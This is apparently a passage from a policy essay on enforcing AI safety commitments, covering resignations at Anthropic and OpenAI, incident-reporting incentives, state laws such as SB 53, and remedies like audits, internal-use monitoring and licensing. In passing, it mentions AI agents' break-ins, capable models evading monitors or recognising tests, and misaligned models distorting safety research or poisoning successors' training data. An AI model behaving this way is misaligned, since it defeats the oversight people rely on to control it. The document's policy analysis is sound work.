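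Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before Coxon left, it had also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). But in February, Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

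David Robinson blames culture more directly. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay published in October, he wrote that the company rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. He objected especially to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

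OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its record in the weeks around his departure is mixed. It paused some training after its agents' break-ins, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. By early October it had cancelled a model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

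The same article reports that Robinson does not think new laws are enough. Yet he wants AI companies to be as careful as nuclear plants and airports, which developed their safety habits under strict regulators. His comparison suggests that culture and enforcement work together.

How a company organises its safety staff may matter as much as what they believe. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier. Critics answered that a team inside research has less power to delay a product. Such a team may see problems sooner but have more trouble stopping a launch. OpenAI had also closed its mission alignment team in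 February. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the team's leader told Platformer the work was "wrapping up".

Public resignations are a poor sample of staff opinion, since satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying. Some resignations also explain little. Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February citing conflicts of values, but NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called his letter "rather cryptic".

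Culture and leadership probably explain more of the difference between Anthropic and xAI than weak enforcement does. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, although both are American companies large enough to draw the same regulators' attention. But none of these former employees worked on safety at xAI, so their statements cannot confirm this explanation. Enforcement could still narrow the gap without changing anyone's values, because a safety team has a stronger case for delaying a launch if going ahead would be illegal.

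### Objections to stronger enforcement

A law written too early may lock in methods that turn out to be useless, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. Ziosi calls this an "evidence dilemma". Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring a result or an honest account of the tests, rather than specific tests, and by reviewing the rules on a fixed schedule. But this flexibility will make it harder for a court to decide whether a company has complied.

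Companies may also do only what the law requires and write vaguer promises. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents suggest this is already happening. The remedy is to ask for facts that are hard to state vaguely. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how long their internal models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. A company could still report a low or false number, but it couldn't use a vague phrase such as "as appropriate". Even then, some companies will treat the required minimum as enough.

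Fear of punishment could make companies hide their problems. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may attract scrutiny by admitting that its models work with little oversight. They recommend sharing sensitive details confidentially with regulators and trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries, but concede that regulators may still dislike what they read.

Whether companies report incidents also depends on the size of the penalties. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million if it reports an incident, and there is a 20% chance that the incident will come out if it stays silent. Silence is cheaper unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $50 million. A regulator can therefore encourage reporting by punishing concealment heavily and being lenient with companies that report promptly. SB 53 does part of this, since having an incident to report is not in itself an offence, but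 its maximum penalty of $1 million gives a large developer little reason to fear being caught.

Disclosure can also intensify the race between developers. If one developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting such figures privately or in less detail.

Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, a point Darren Kimura made to Quiroz-Gutierrez about OpenAI's proposal for California. A revenue threshold protects start-ups from most of the cost, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could limit the exemption to expensive duties, such as audits, and still require every developer of a sufficiently capable model to report incidents and secure the model's weights.

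Finally, companies complain about conflicting state laws. California, New York and Illinois all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Many of the differences between these laws are in strictness. For an incident that both states cover, a developer that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Complying with different definitions and forms still costs money, and a new state law could directly conflict with an existing one. A federal law at least as strict as the existing ones would remove the duplication without weakening enforcement.

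### What each remedy would supply

The earlier distinction between a duty, verification and a sanction helps to compare the main proposals.

| Remedy | Missing part it supplies | Where it would help most | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required audits | Verification | Skipped tests and unnoticed flaws | Auditors may favour clients who choose and pay them |
| Wider incident reporting | A duty to report, which gives regulators information | Near misses and less severe failures | A company can't report what it hasn't noticed |
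| Required monitoring of internal use | A duty to look, and records to check | Failures in research and testing | Capable models may evade the monitors |
| Larger penalties | Sanction | Work skipped to save time or money | Little effect if breaches stay hidden |
| Liability | Sanction, after harm | Losses to identifiable victims | A catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth |
| Licensing | All three, before release or training | Dangerous models, and the race itself if it covers training | Officials must judge risks that experts can't yet measure well |

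Stanford Law School's analysis of SB 53 identified several gaps that audits and licensing could fill. It rated the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, and the law didn't reach the top level on any of them. Safety, accountability and governance each got the second-lowest rating, "vague", partly because the law doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, require audits or create a dedicated regulator. SB 1047 would have scored higher on all three. SB 53 did worst on data stewardship and explainability, but these have little to do with whether companies keep their safety promises.

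Raising penalties is the simplest change, since a legislature only has to amend a number, but California would still have no inspectors to find breaches.

Monitoring how companies use their own models internally would fill the largest gap in regulators' knowledge. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, and the EU code requires a description of how a model is used, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts to disclose. Companies now use their models to write code, produce training data and do safety research. A misaligned or compromised model could distort that research or poison its successor's training data. Charnock and colleagues would therefore also ask developers whether they have tried to make their models fool the monitors. A law could require that test now, while researchers work on monitors that are harder to fool.

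Licensing could slow the race between companies as well as regulate individual models, but only if it limited training or the pace of research. If companies needed a licence only to sell a model, they could keep racing with models they use internally. Licensing also depends more than the other rules on reliable tests, and tests are less reliable when models recognise them, which Coxon told Axios is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

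The need for better evidence is the main argument for starting with disclosure and adding stricter duties later. AEI calls required transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi also supports starting this way, because SB 53 can produce evidence for later laws, but says regulation should not end there. The report recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in a gradual approach.

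Starting with disclosure works only if somebody checks what companies disclose, since a legislature may learn little more from a second year of unverified reports. This approach also takes time. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's first recommendations for updating its definitions are due in 2027. If competing companies can get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, stricter duties could take effect after it ends. Legislators could shorten the delay by writing those duties now and specifying what would trigger them, such as a serious loss of control at any covered developer.
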